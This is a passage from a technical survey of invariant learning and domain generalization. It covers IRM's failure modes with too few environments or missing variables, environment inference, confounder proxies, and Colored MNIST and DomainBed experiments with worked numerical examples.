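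Ahuja and colleagues also calculated how many labelled cases IRM needs. Their bound guarantees coefficients within a distance δ of the ideal ones if the number of cases is proportional to 1/δ⁴, so halving δ takes 16 times as many cases. ERM approaches its own solution at the same rate. Under covariate shift, the two solutions are identical and neither method has a clear advantage. When some inputs are effects of Y, or share a hidden cause with it, ERM approaches the wrong predictor, and more data does not correct the error.

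The total number of cases can be misleading if one group is small. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognize blond hair in 162,770 photographs of celebrities, of which only 1,387 showed blond men. When trained until they fitted every photograph, the ERM and GroupDRO models both had an accuracy of 41.1% on the worst group. GroupDRO had no advantage because the training error was already close to zero in every group. With a strong penalty on large weights, which prevents a perfect fit, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% for GroupDRO and 37.8% for ERM. Average accuracy was 93.5% for GroupDRO and 95.8% for ERM.

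The training data must also cover the right range. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) prove in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* that a model that depends only on the stable factors, and fits its training environment as well as possible, is also optimal in a new environment. This holds if every value of the stable factors in the new environment also occurs in training, even if other features take values never seen before. In the hospital example, a flexible model trained on workers with low exposure may learn the correct, invariant relationship over that range but still have no basis for predicting the effects of heavy exposure.

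## Theory: too few environments and missing variables

Invariant methods compare training environments to find out which features are safe to use. The comparison can fail in two ways. An unstable relationship may look the same in every training environment, so the comparison can't detect it. Or a variable that affects Y may be missing from the inputs, in which case the inputs may have no stable relationship to Y. Both failures can occur in very simple problems, even with unlimited data from each environment.

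### How many environments are enough

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses IRM, a method for learning a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every training environment. In the paper's model, the label Y is +1 or −1. Stable features have mean Y·μ_c and the same noise variance in every environment. Unstable features have mean Y·μ_e, and both μ_e and the noise variance depend on the environment. The inputs mix the two kinds of feature, just as the pixels of a photograph depend on both the animal and the background.

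When the mixing is linear, the outcome depends on the number of training environments, E, and the number of unstable features, d_e. If E > d_e and the environments differ enough, every linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint and has any predictive value ignores the unstable features. If E ≤ d_e and the means μ_e are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses unstable features and has a lower error than the best invariant predictor. IRM minimizes error among the representations that satisfy its constraint, so it selects this one over the invariant predictor.

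The smallest interesting case has two unstable features and two environments. Let Y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Z₁ and Z₂ have means Y·μ and independent normal noise of variance 1. In environment A, μ = (1, 0), so Z₁ is informative and Z₂ is pure noise. In environment B, μ = (0, 1), and the roles are reversed. Neither feature is invariant alone. For any feature T with mean Y·m and normal noise of variance v, however, the log-odds of Y are

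log [P(Y=1|T) / P(Y=−1|T)] = (2m/v) · T

The sum S = Z₁ + Z₂ has m = 1 and v = 2 in both environments, A and B, so its log-odds are S in both and it looks invariant.

We can add one stable feature C, with mean 0.5·Y and variance 1, so that the log-odds of Y given C alone are C in every environment. The noise terms are independent, so the best predictor from both C and S has log-odds C + S in A and in B. The table lists the accuracy of each predictor.

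| Predictor | A: μ = (1, 0) | B: μ = (0, 1) | μ = (1, 1) | μ = (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C alone | 69% | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| S alone | 76% | 76% | 92% | 8% |
| C + S | 81% | 81% | 93% | 19% |
| Correct log-odds given S | S | S | 2S | −2S |

All three predictors satisfy IRM's constraint in A and B, and C + S has the lowest error, so IRM selects it. At μ = (−1, −1) the sign of S reverses, and C + S is right in only 19% of cases. Linear versions of ERM, V-REx and GroupDRO also select C + S, because it has the lowest average loss of any linear classifier and the same loss in A and B. Even S alone, which ignores the stable feature, beats C in both training environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such purely unstable predictors exist whenever E ≤ d_e, and that they beat the invariant predictor in every environment where the unstable signal is strong enough.

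A third training environment with μ = (1, 1) would have ruled out the sum S, because the best coefficient on S there is 2 instead of 1. It would also have ruled out every other combination b₁Z₁ + b₂Z₂, since equal coefficients in all three environments require b₁ = b₂ = b₁ + b₂, which holds only if both are zero. But a third environment with μ = (2, −1) would not have ruled out the sum, which still has mean Y there. In this example, the three means must not lie on one straight line. In general, Rosenfeld and colleagues require that no environment's mean be a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to 1, and they add a mild condition on the variances.

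The earlier theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues gives a sufficient number of environments but doesn't show what happens with fewer. With three stable and six unstable features, it requires more than nine. Rosenfeld and colleagues lower this to more than six and prove that six are too few. They also simulated this case with data where the stable features gave an accuracy of 71.9% and the unstable ones allowed 99.8%. With up to six environments, IRM generally did about as well as ERM and failed badly when the unstable correlations reversed, although it occasionally found the invariant solution with exactly six. With seven or more, it did far better than ERM under the reversal. Even then, the penalty weight and learning rate needed careful tuning to keep IRM from collapsing to the ERM solution.

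For images, the theorem is discouraging, because Rosenfeld and colleagues expect the unstable features to far outnumber the environments. Several replies reduce the requirement by extracting more information from each environment:

- Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, proposed one algorithm that compares class averages and still needs d_e + 1 environments, and another that also uses variances and covariances and needs only a fixed number.
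- *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) needs a number that grows only logarithmically, if the covariances of the unstable features differ between environments in a generic, random way.
- *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) uses the averages of k classes and needs about d_e/k + 1 environments. With 100 unstable features and ten classes, that is 11 instead of 101.

The example shows why variances help. If the noise in Z₁ has variance 4 in environment B, then within each class S has variance 2 in A and 5 in B. A method that requires each class to have the same average and variance in every environment can therefore reject S, and every other combination of Z₁ and Z₂, using only these two environments. IRM could still accept Z₁ + 1.74·Z₂, whose best coefficient is about 0.50 in both environments.

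These methods assume more than IRM does, because they require the stable features to have the same distribution within each class in every environment, whereas IRM needs only a stable average of Y given those features. Dust exposure in the example of hospitals A and B would violate this stronger assumption. Exposure was the stable cause, but among workers with the same loss of lung function Y, average exposure was Y/2 in hospital A and 2Y/3 in hospital B.

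### Nonlinear representations

Arjovsky and colleagues had no proof for nonlinear representations, but they hoped that each new environment would again remove one degree of freedom, until only the invariant representation remained. They suggested that two environments had been enough in their experiments because the average of Y given Φ could not match across both unless Φ captured the causal relationship. The sum S shows that this does not hold for every problem.

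Rosenfeld and colleagues show that in the nonlinear case counting environments does not help in the same way. They construct a representation as follows:

1. In the space of unstable features, draw a ball around each training environment's means, large enough to contain almost all of its cases.
2. Inside the balls, let the representation return only the stable features.
3. Outside the balls, let it return all the features, and use the ERM classifier on top.

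On the training data, this predictor is almost identical to the invariant one. The share of training cases outside the balls shrinks exponentially with the number of unstable features, d_e. For 100 unstable features and one choice of radius, the paper's formula puts this share below 4 in a million. IRM's penalty is roughly proportional to the square of the share, so the penalty is close to zero. In a new environment whose mean is far from all the training means, nearly every case falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the unstable correlations are also strongly reversed, its error can exceed 97%.

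This theorem proves that a bad solution with a nearly perfect score exists, but not that training will find it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that it relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorize where the training data lie. Still, a low penalty on the training data cannot rule out such a solution, and Rosenfeld and colleagues note that telling the two predictors apart would take exponentially many examples. The problem would disappear if the training environments covered the whole range of unstable features, but Rosenfeld and colleagues would then expect ERM to do just as well.

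### Non-invariant predictors that satisfy the penalty

Kamath and colleagues found a different failure that adding environments may not fix. It comes from replacing exact IRM with IRMv1, which checks only whether rescaling all predictions would reduce the error in some environment, so it can miss other improvements to the classifier.

Their example has two inputs, each +1 or −1. X₁ differs from Y in 10% of cases in every environment. X₂ differs from Y with probability β, which is 0.2 in one training environment and 0.25 in the other. In the test environment β is 0.9, so X₂ usually has the opposite sign from Y. The loss is half the squared error. The "scalar" version of IRM is the limit of IRMv1 as the penalty weight grows.

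| Method | Prediction when X₁ = X₂ = 1 | Prediction when X₁ = 1, X₂ = −1 | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Loss at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scalar IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Exact IRM ignores X₂, as intended. Scalar IRM depends on X₂ more than ERM does, and its test loss is the highest of the three. Scalar IRM satisfies the constraint because its errors cancel. At β = 0.2, the correct averages of Y for the two combinations are 0.946 and 0.385. Its predictions, 0.956 and 0.294, are slightly too high for the first combination, which is common, and much too low for the second, which is rare. Scaling all predictions by the same factor would improve one and worsen the other by the same amount. At β = 0.25, the correct averages are 0.929 and 0.5, and the errors cancel again.

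Adding more training environments with β below 0.28 leaves the choice unchanged, however many are added. Increasing the penalty makes the result worse, because the predictor moves smoothly from the ERM solution towards the scalar one. The failure depends on the values used. In the original coloured-digits problem, where X₁ is wrong in 25% of cases and β is 0.1 and 0.2 in training, scalar and exact IRM agree. Their loss at β = 0.9 is 0.375, compared with 0.985 for ERM. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with the unfavourable values, IRMv1 lost its advantage and did about as well as ERM.

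Exact IRM can also fail. In a second example, two inputs take the values −1, 0 and 1, and the average of Y is 0.3X₁ given X₁ and 0.3X₂ given X₂ in every environment. Both predictors are invariant, but no predictor that uses both inputs is. The X₁ predictor's loss is always 0.47, while the X₂ predictor's loss is 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ controls how often X₂ is 0 and therefore uninformative. If θ is negative in every training environment, for example −0.1, IRM selects X₂ because its loss is lower. If θ later rises to 0.3, X₂ becomes nearly useless because it is 0 in 93% of cases, and the loss rises to 0.497, even though the average of Y given X₂ has not changed.

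A strict constraint may also leave no useful predictor when samples are finite, because relationships that are equal in the population are never exactly equal in a sample. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which scalar IRM works, changed the probabilities by at most 0.005 to imitate sampling error, and got the predictor that always returns 0. A moderate penalty avoids this, but they know of no principled way to choose its weight.

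They also asked when invariance in the training environments extends to new ones. Suppose a parameter θ, such as time or temperature, determines the distribution in each environment. Invariance may not extend to new environments even if the distribution changes continuously with θ. In their counterexample, a relationship holds in every environment with θ between 0 and ¼, all of which are in the training data, but fails for larger θ. If the distribution is an *analytic* function of θ, such as a polynomial, its behaviour on a small interval determines it everywhere. Two training environments are then almost always enough for the invariance found by exact IRM to extend to the rest, provided the inputs take finitely many values. The analytic assumption excludes sudden changes in the relationship, such as those caused by a new rule or an epidemic.

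### When the stable features already determine the label

In the examples so far, the unstable features carried information about Y that the stable ones lacked. But people who label photographs of animals normally look at the animal, so the background adds no information about the label once the animal's shape is known. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call the stable features *fully informative* in this case. IRM can still fail here, no matter how many environments there are.

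Suppose a stable input X_I and an unstable input X_V are each 0 or 1 in training, and Y always equals X_I. X_V agrees with X_I in more than half the cases, at a rate that differs between environments. A rule that predicts 1 when X_I + 0.5·X_V exceeds 0.75 is right for all four combinations of inputs, so its error is zero in every training environment and IRM does not rule it out. The weight on X_V is unnecessary but harmless as long as X_V stays 0 or 1. If X_V later takes the value 2 while X_I is 0, the sum is 1 and the rule wrongly predicts 1.

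New values of the stable features are a bigger problem. If there is a gap between the two classes in the training data, many boundaries separate them equally well. Ahuja and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can then guarantee the lowest possible error when new cases may fall where these boundaries disagree. Linear regression is easier because a line fitted over one range also predicts correctly outside it if the true relationship is linear.

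Their remedy, an *information bottleneck*, selects the predictor whose output has the lowest entropy (a measure of how much the output varies) among the accurate predictors that satisfy IRM's constraint. In practice they penalize the output's variance. A representation that keeps both inputs has a higher entropy than one that keeps only X_I, so the bottleneck drops X_V. The invariance constraint is still necessary, because the bottleneck alone favours an unstable effect of Y when the stable signal is a more complicated combination of several inputs.

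For this guarantee, Ahuja and colleagues assume that the stable features take no new values, that a gap separates the classes, and that in the training data the unstable features are a linear function of the stable ones plus independent noise. When the unstable features carry extra information about Y, as Z₁ and Z₂ do, their guarantee for linear regression still requires more than 2d environments for d inputs. The bottleneck therefore addresses a different failure from the one in Rosenfeld's theorem.

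In a constructed test with fully informative features and three environments, ERM had an error of 0.42 and IRM had 0.45, and adding the bottleneck reduced both to 0.00. With six environments, ERM with the bottleneck had an error of 0.02, but IRM with the bottleneck had 0.43. Ahuja and colleagues attribute weak results of IRM with the bottleneck on one image dataset to the tuning of its two penalties.

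### Finding environments in pooled data

Many datasets have no environment labels, and several methods try to infer them from the inputs and targets alone. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that this is impossible without further information. Their counterexample has two binary inputs and two equally common environments, which someone has pooled. Two different processes could have produced the data:

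- X₁ is stable and agrees with Y in 75% of cases. X₂ agrees with Y in 80% of cases in one environment and 90% in the other, or 85% overall.
- X₂ is stable and agrees with Y in 85% of cases. X₁ agrees with Y in 80% of cases in one environment and 70% in the other, or 75% overall.

In both processes, whether X₁ agrees with Y is independent of whether X₂ does. After pooling, both inputs agree with Y in 63.75% of cases, only X₁ does in 11.25%, only X₂ in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%. Since these shares are the same for both processes, an algorithm that sees only the pooled data must return the same predictor for both, and that predictor depends on an unstable input in at least one of them. The general theorem is that whenever unstable features are related to Y, some other division into stable and unstable features fits the pooled distribution equally well.

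Lin and colleagues tested this on images with two datasets of coloured digits. In the first, the digit's shape is stable and its colour is unstable. In the second, the roles are swapped. In the test data, the unstable feature agrees with the label in only 10% of cases.

| Method | Environment labels | Shape stable | Colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
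| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL first trains an ordinary model and then uses it to infer environments. This works if the ordinary model has learned mainly the unstable feature, as it does in the first dataset but not in the second. EIIL succeeds on the usual version of the test because this built-in assumption happens to hold there.

The reply in the same paper is to use side information, such as the time or place at which someone recorded each case. The method, ZIN, learns a function that divides cases into environments according to this information, and chooses the division that makes the current predictor look as unstable as possible. It then trains the predictor to be invariant across that division. Lin and colleagues show that two conditions are sufficient and, given some technical assumptions, necessary:

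1. Once the stable features are known, no division based on the side information may help predict Y.
2. For every unstable feature, some division must reveal that its relationship to Y changes.

The first condition excludes direct causes and effects of Y. In a test of land cover recognition from satellite data, with training data from outside Africa and test data from Africa, accuracy was 58.3% for ERM, 66.1% for ZIN with location and 62.5% for ZIN with climate variables. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy with climate variables than with location to the fact that climate itself helps predict land cover.

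When time is the side information, the first condition means that P(Y | stable features) did not drift during the training period. In a simulation that met this condition, an unstable feature agreed with Y in 99.9% of the earlier cases and 70% of the later ones, while a stable feature agreed with Y in 90% of cases throughout. In the worst test environment, ZIN's accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 85.5% for IRM given the true environments and 57.3% for ERM. If the stable relationship had also drifted, the condition would have been violated, and ZIN could have discarded the feature it was supposed to keep.

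### When a cause of Y is missing

Even ideal environments do not help if the inputs lack a variable whose behaviour changes. Let X_I be the observed causes of Y and let Z now stand for an unobserved cause, like the epidemic in the earlier example of the clinic. P^e(Y|X_I) is then an average of P(Y|X_I, z) over the values of Z, with weights P^e(z|X_I). If X_I and Z together are all the direct causes of Y, and the process producing Y never changes, only the weights can differ between environments. For a Z that is 0 or 1, the change in P(Y=1|x) between environments e and e′ is therefore

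[P(Y=1|x, Z=1) − P(Y=1|x, Z=0)] · [P^e′(Z=1|x) − P^e(Z=1|x)]

The relationship changes if both factors are nonzero, that is, if Y depends on Z at this x and Z has become more or less common at this x.

For example, let P(Y=1|x, Z=1) = 0.9 and P(Y=1|x, Z=0) = 0.2. In the training environments, Z = 1 in 10% of cases at x, so P(Y=1|x) = 0.1 · 0.9 + 0.9 · 0.2 = 0.27. Later, Z = 1 in 60% of cases at x, so P(Y=1|x) = 0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.2 = 0.62. The increase is 0.35 = 0.7 · 0.5, which matches the formula.

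| At input x | Z = 1 in 10% of cases | Z = 1 in 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| P(Y=1\|x) | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy of the old rule (predict 0) | 73% | 38% |
| Accuracy of the best rule without Z | 73% | 62% |
| Accuracy of the best rule with Z | 81% | 86% |

The mechanism has not changed, and a model that included Z would have become more accurate. For a model that omits Z, the same event is concept drift, and the old rule is now wrong more often than right.

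An unobserved cause that only adds stable noise does not violate the invariance assumption. If Z = 1 in 10% of cases at x in every environment, P(Y=1|x) is 0.27 everywhere. Not observing Z lowers the best possible accuracy from 81% to 73%, but the predictor does not become outdated. In an intermediate case, Z adds to a numerical Y, and its average given X_I stays constant across environments while its variance changes. P(Y|X_I) then changes but the average of Y given X_I does not, so a predictor of the average remains correct.

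The frequency of Z given X_I matters, and the overall frequency of Z can be misleading. For example, epidemics may become more common only because cold days do. If they are still as common as before at each temperature, a model that uses temperature is unaffected. P(Y|x) can also change while the overall frequency of Z stays the same. Suppose x is 0 or 1 equally often, and Z = 1 in 10% of cases at x = 0 and 60% at x = 1. If these two shares are later swapped, Z = 1 in 35% of all cases both before and after, but P(Y|x) has changed at both values of x.

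How a method responds depends on whether the share of cases at x with Z = 1 varied across the training environments. If it was 10% in some and 60% in others, the instability is visible in the training data. ICP then tends to reject every set of inputs, and IRM shifts to other features or loses accuracy. If the share was 10% in all of them, X_I passes every test but fails once the share changes.

### Replacing the missing variable

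When the unobserved variable also affects the inputs, it is a *hidden confounder* and can reverse the direction of a relationship. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Shift Happens* that invariant relationships are then not enough, and that a model should also learn relationships specific to each environment.

Suppose severity U is 1 in one hospital ward and 5 in another. Doctors give doses X that average U and vary within each ward with variance 1, and recovery is Y = X − 2U. Within each ward, one more unit of the drug raises Y by 1. But the ward with higher doses has worse recoveries, so the pooled regression of Y on X has a slope of −0.6. In a similar simulation, Reddy and colleagues found that linear regression learned the wrong direction and that IRM, V-REx and GroupDRO behaved similarly.

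Adding summaries of each environment's inputs, such as the mean, standard deviation and quantiles, recovered the right direction. In the example, if M is the average dose in a ward, then Y = X − 2M holds in both wards, so M takes the place of the unobserved severity. The predictor works in a new ward without recovery data from it, provided a batch of its doses is available and its doctors choose doses by the same rule. If doctors instead give every ward the same average dose, M contains no information about severity.

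Reddy and colleagues also recommend adding other variables that carry information about the confounder, even if they do not cause Y. In their simulation, such a proxy did better than the summaries. A model may therefore benefit from inputs that a strictly causal selection would remove. This approach adds the assumption that the relationship between the proxy and the confounder stays the same under the shift. The forecasting method of Liu and colleagues instead assumes that the missing variable shifts and rescales the whole forecast window, and it uses no proxy.

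Sometimes the missing variable becomes available later, but without labels. *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models* (Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf, 2023) describes two medical laboratories. The first records lifestyle X₁, blood tests X₂ and disease Y. The second records blood tests X₂ and genomic data X₃, but not Y. The task is to predict Y from X₂ and X₃, although neither laboratory records both X₃ and Y. *Out-of-variable generalization* is the paper's term for prediction in an environment whose combination of variables does not occur in any training environment.

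The first laboratory's predictor is not enough. Its average over X₁ must equal the second laboratory's predictor averaged over X₃, but Guo and colleagues prove that infinitely many predictors satisfy this condition, including some that are arbitrarily far from the right one. The additional information is in the errors. They assume that

Y = φ(X₁, X₂, X₃) + ε

where the three causes are independent of one another, φ is smooth and ε is independent, normally distributed noise. The first laboratory's best predictor is approximately φ with X₃ fixed at its mean μ₃. For given values of X₁ and X₂, its error is then approximately

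φ′ · (X₃ − μ₃) + ε

where φ′ is the effect on Y of a small change in X₃. Cube this error and take the average. The cross terms vanish because X₃ − μ₃ and ε both average to zero, and the average of ε³ is zero for normal noise. What remains is

average of error³ = φ′³ · average of (X₃ − μ₃)³

The first laboratory can measure the left side, and the second can measure the average of (X₃ − μ₃)³. If these are 16 and 2, for example, then φ′³ = 8 and X₃ raises Y by 2 per unit. Squared errors would not be enough, because they also contain the unknown variance of ε. The method needs X₃ to be skewed, because the average of (X₃ − μ₃)³ is zero when X₃ is symmetric.

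In simulations with linear relationships, the mean squared error was 0.32 for this method, 0.31 for a model trained on complete data and 0.52 for a model that used only the shared variable. With random nonlinear functions that included a term in X₃², which the theory does not cover, the errors were 0.67, 0.18 and 1.46, respectively. Guo and colleagues say they are far from having a robust method for practical problems.

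Their setting also has no distribution shift. X₃ behaves the same way in both laboratories, so it is an unobserved cause that adds stable noise. The method also could not have recovered Z in the example with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2. Y is binary in that example, and all we can learn from the old data at a given x is that Y = 1 in 27% of cases. The errors would be the same whether they came from a hidden variable with a large effect or from pure chance.

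### Conditions that any method must meet

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, identify two necessary conditions for a classifier to be optimal in every environment, including unseen ones. The classifier must be optimal in each training environment, and its representation must keep all the information that the inputs contain about the stable features, though it may keep other information too.

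The sufficient conditions are harder to meet. Besides being optimal in the training environments, the classifier needs one of the following:

- a representation that responds only to the stable features;
- training environments that together cover every combination of stable and unstable features;
- optimality on every artificial change to the data that leaves the stable features intact.

With few environments, nobody can verify these conditions. In practice, methods designed to meet them only narrow the set of candidate predictors, and Vuong and colleagues argue that they may eliminate good predictors as well as bad ones.

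Vuong and colleagues object to the information bottleneck for this reason. Suppose a camel's hump and its face each identify it perfectly in the training photographs. The most compressed representation keeps only one, say the hump, and then fails on a drawing that shows only the face. In a test with photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, they held out each style in turn and increased the weight of the bottleneck from 1 to 10 and then to 100. Average accuracy fell from 88.1% to 86.5% and then 75.8%, and accuracy on sketches fell from 82.6% to 78.5% and then 44.1%. This is evidence against strong compression when there are few environments. It does not contradict the theorem by Ahuja and colleagues, because these images may not satisfy its assumptions. Vuong and colleagues favour combining several models instead, because different models are likely to preserve different stable features.

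Besides unlimited data from each training environment, the analysis by Vuong and colleagues makes two assumptions of its own. First, every value of the stable causes occurs somewhere in training. Second, if two different values of the causes can produce the same input x, they give the same probabilities for Y. The missing-variable example violates the second assumption, because the same x occurs with Z = 0 and Z = 1, and P(Y=1) is 0.2 in one case and 0.9 in the other. No single prediction at x is optimal both when P(Y=1|x) is 0.27 and when it is 0.62, so the predictor that all these methods look for does not exist.

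## Experiments on constructed data

If an invariant method does badly on hospital records, it is hard to tell whether no stable feature existed or the method missed it. With constructed data, the researcher decides which feature is stable, how the unstable one changes between environments and how accurate the best invariant predictor can be. Any shortfall from that accuracy comes from the method, its settings or the amount of data. However, the sufficiency and invariance assumptions hold only because the researcher wrote them into the program that generates the data.

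### Colored MNIST

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from the paper that introduced IRM. Arjovsky and colleagues started from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, and gave each image a label and a colour:

1. Give digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip the label with probability 0.25.
3. Colour the image red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, then swap the colour with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

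The digit therefore predicts the label with 75% accuracy in both the training and test images. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of the images in one training set and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. Because of the label noise added in step 2, colour is right more often than the digit when the two disagree in training, so the most accurate rule for the training images ignores the digit. Without the noise, a model could predict every label from the digit and would gain nothing from colour.

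| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Colour alone (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Best invariant predictor (calculated) | 75% | 75% |

ERM's training accuracy is higher than any rule based on digit and colour could achieve on new images, so the network had probably also memorized some of the noise. The greyscale model shows how well ordinary training can do once someone knows that colour is misleading. IRM had to learn this from a difference of ten percentage points between two environments, and its accuracy came within about six points of the greyscale model's. It was not perfectly invariant, and the remaining differences between environments were largest where the network's output was most extreme. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that it had too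 few images there to learn from.

Other ways of colouring the digits gave different results. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), each label had two colours, and IRM did no better than ERM under either of two ways of forming environments, although a greyscale model worked perfectly. If the labels shared no colours, colour identified the label exactly in every training environment, so IRM would have had no basis for rejecting colour. Kamath and colleagues also swapped the roles, making colour stable and the digit unstable, and this setup showed most clearly the weakness they had found in IRMv1, the practical version of IRM.

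*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) reports that IRM's test accuracy rises from 66.8% to 72.2% if the training environments swap the colour with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 instead of 0.1 and 0.2. However, if those two environments are equally large, colour agrees with the label in exactly half of the pooled images. Colour would then not help ERM predict the label either, so the higher score is weak evidence that IRM's penalty helps.

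### ERM and IRM with more data

Ahuja and colleagues asked when IRM is worth using, and how much data it needs. Their simplest bounds apply to covariate shift and a finite list of M candidate predictors. With probability at least 1 − δ, ERM finds a predictor whose error is within ν of the lowest possible if the number of training cases exceeds

(8L²/ν²) · log(2M/δ)

where L is the largest possible loss on a single case. For IRM, the number must exceed both

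(8L²/ν²) · log(4M/δ) and (16L′⁴/ε²) · log(2/δ)

Here L′ bounds the gradient that IRM penalizes, and ε is the amount by which the penalty may exceed zero. The second expression does not grow with M, so with enough candidates the first determines IRM's requirement. For a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the first expression is only 4% larger than ERM's requirement.

If some inputs are effects of Y, or share a hidden cause with it, only IRM approaches the ideal predictor. In a linear model with enough varied environments, its coefficients are within √ε of the ideal ones if the number of cases exceeds

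(16L′⁴/ε²) · log(2M/δ)

To test these predictions, Ahuja and colleagues trained both methods on three main versions of the coloured digits:

- **Covariate shift:** The labels have no noise. Colour is random, but the researchers mostly keep training images whose colour matches the label and test images whose colour does not. The digit always determines the label, so P(Y|X) stays the same.
- **Anti-causal:** This is the original Colored MNIST, in which colour is an effect of the label.
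- **Confounded:** Colour depends on whether step 2 flipped the label. Digit and colour together then predict the label better than the digit alone, until the relationship reverses in the test environment.

The table lists the error in the test environment, averaged over ten trials. The best invariant predictor has an error of 0% in the first version and 25% in the other two.

| Shift | Method | 1,000 images | 5,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
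|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | ERM | 47.3% | 23.9% | 15.8% | 9.9% | 8.2% |
| Covariate | IRM | 42.8% | 28.9% | 14.8% | 11.2% | 9.6% |
| Anti-causal | ERM | 78.0% | 75.2% | 74.7% | 69.9% | 72.0% |
| Anti-causal | IRM | 77.1% | 74.9% | 60.4% | 49.6% | 32.8% |
| Confounded | ERM | 65.2% | 67.9% | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.6% |
| Confounded | IRM | 65.6% | 67.6% | 59.3% | 47.0% | 44.9% |

Under covariate shift, neither ERM nor IRM is consistently better, and the gap between them is small. In the other two versions, ERM hardly improves with more data, as the theory predicts. But IRM is no better than ERM with 5,000 images or fewer, even though a stable feature exists and can be identified from the environments. With confounding, IRM's error is only slightly below the 50% of random guessing even with 60,000 images. The experiments support the theory's qualitative predictions more than its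 details, because the theorem requires the number of environments to grow with the number of inputs, and these images came from just two environments.

A regression experiment in the same paper shows that the size of ERM's bias matters too. The data had ten inputs and a hidden common cause. With 50 cases, the squared distance from the ideal coefficients was 1.48 for ERM and 0.59 for IRM. With 2,000 cases, it was 0.07 for both, because the hidden cause biased ERM very little in this set-up.

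### Who chooses the penalty weight

IRM's penalty needs a weight, and someone has to choose it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing such settings. Their software, DomainBed, tuned ERM, IRM, GroupDRO and six other methods in the same way. For each method and test environment, it tried twenty random combinations of settings and picked the best by one of three rules:

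- **Training-domain validation** picks the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training environments.
- **Leave-one-domain-out** trains without one of the training environments, measures accuracy on it, and repeats this for each of the others.
- **Test-domain validation** picks the settings with the highest accuracy on labelled images from the test environment.

The table lists the accuracies on Colored MNIST when the test environment was the one with reversed colours.

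| Rule for choosing settings | ERM | GroupDRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 10.0% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| Test-domain validation | 30.0% | 37.4% | 65.2% |

IRM comes close to its original 66.9% only under the third rule. Under the other two, it is only as accurate as a model that follows colour. Training-domain validation selects a weak penalty because that produces a colour-based model, which is right on about 85% of held-out training images, while a strong penalty produces a digit-based model, which is right on at most 75%. Leaving out one of two environments doesn't help, because each trial then trains on a single environment, which leaves IRM with nothing to compare, and colour still predicts the label in the environment left out.

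Twenty labelled test images would be enough to reverse the ranking, since the digit-based model would get about 15 right and the colour-based model about 2. Those labels carry information about the new P(Y|X), which is unavailable in zero-shot prediction. Someone who had them could beat any invariant predictor by predicting the opposite of what the colour suggests, which is right in 90% of test cases. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider test-domain validation a valid way to benchmark methods, and they point out that with unrestricted access to the test environment, one could train on it. The 65.2% shows that some setting of IRM yields a nearly invariant predictor, but a user without test labels would not have known which one.

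Ahuja and colleagues chose the penalty weight by training-domain validation, and IRM still did well. But their four candidate weights ranged from 10,000 to 100,000, so validation could not have selected a weak penalty. In effect, the researchers had decided in advance to distrust the strongest relationship in the training data. That decision is reasonable if one knows how the data were generated, but it was not based on the validation images.

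DomainBed also tested on each of the other two environments, with the reversed one included in the training data. Colour then agreed with the label in 45% or 50% of the pooled training images, so it was of little use, and ERM reached about 73%. Averaging over all three test environments can therefore hide the complete failure of ERM and IRM on the reversed one. With training-domain validation, the average was 52.0% for ERM and 51.8% for IRM. Across all seven of DomainBed's image datasets, no method's average exceeded ERM's by more than one percentage point under any of the rules.

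### Later experiments on diversity and sample size

These early experiments did not establish how different the environments have to be. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) calls IRM "doubly underspecified" in practice, because the training data contain only some of the environments and finitely many examples from each. Recent studies have varied both the set of training environments and the number of examples from each.

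Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, made two training environments more and more alike. Their data have five causes of Y and five effects of Y. A number e, which sets the standard deviation of the causes and of the noise in the effects, was 0.2 in the first environment and 2, 1 or 0.6 in the second. The right predictor gives every cause a weight of 1 and every effect a weight of 0, and the table lists the mean squared errors of the learned weights.

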